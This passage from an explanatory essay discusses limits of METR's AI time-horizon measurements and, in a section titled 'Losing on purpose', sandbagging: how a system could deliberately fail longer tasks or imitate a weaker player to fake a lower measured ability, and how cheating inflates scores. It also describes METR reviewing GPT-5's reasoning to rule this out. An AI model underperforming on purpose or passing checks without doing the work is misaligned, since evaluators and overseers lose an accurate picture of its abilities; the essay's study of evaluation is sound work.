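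METR's tasks are also better defined than most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and criteria that a computer can check. A person who already knows a project would often finish the equivalent work faster than METR's contractors, who are new to it. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original suite.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the difference at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, for tasks that the models complete 80 per cent of the time. The comparison is indirect, because Naam set the companies' internal data against horizons inferred from a general capability index, not against METR's own measurements of the same models. Still, even a much smaller factor would be a serious problem for using time horizons to make predictions about a workplace, though less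 of a problem for comparing two models on the same tasks.

### Losing on purpose

AlphaGo won by small margins because its goal was to win, regardless of the margin. Changing such a system's goal or giving its opponent a large handicap reveals the strength that small margins hide.

A system that deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, would not respond in this way. Suppose a program could give a professional three stones but aims to look as if it could give only one. It could lose on purpose at two stones, and the measured break-even handicap would be the one it chose. On METR's tasks, it could fail everything longer than two hours, and the curve would show a two-hour horizon. Grading its moves would measure only the strength it displayed, and consistency checks would find nothing if it imitated a weaker player well.

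A system that solves a hard task without cheating has therefore shown that it can, but one that fails may have been unable to solve it or may not have tried. If a system might be sandbagging, all of the methods above give at best a lower limit on its ability. Cheating causes the opposite error, because a system that passes the checks without doing the work appears stronger than it is. METR uses automatic tools and human reviewers to look for such runs before it publishes a horizon.

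Ruling out deliberate underperformance takes evidence beyond the scores. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR further confidence that the measurements were not misleading. The strength of this evidence depends on how accurate the developer's answers are and how closely the model's written reasoning matches the way it reaches decisions. AlphaGo left no written reasoning, but its goal was public and simple enough to explain its half-point wins.
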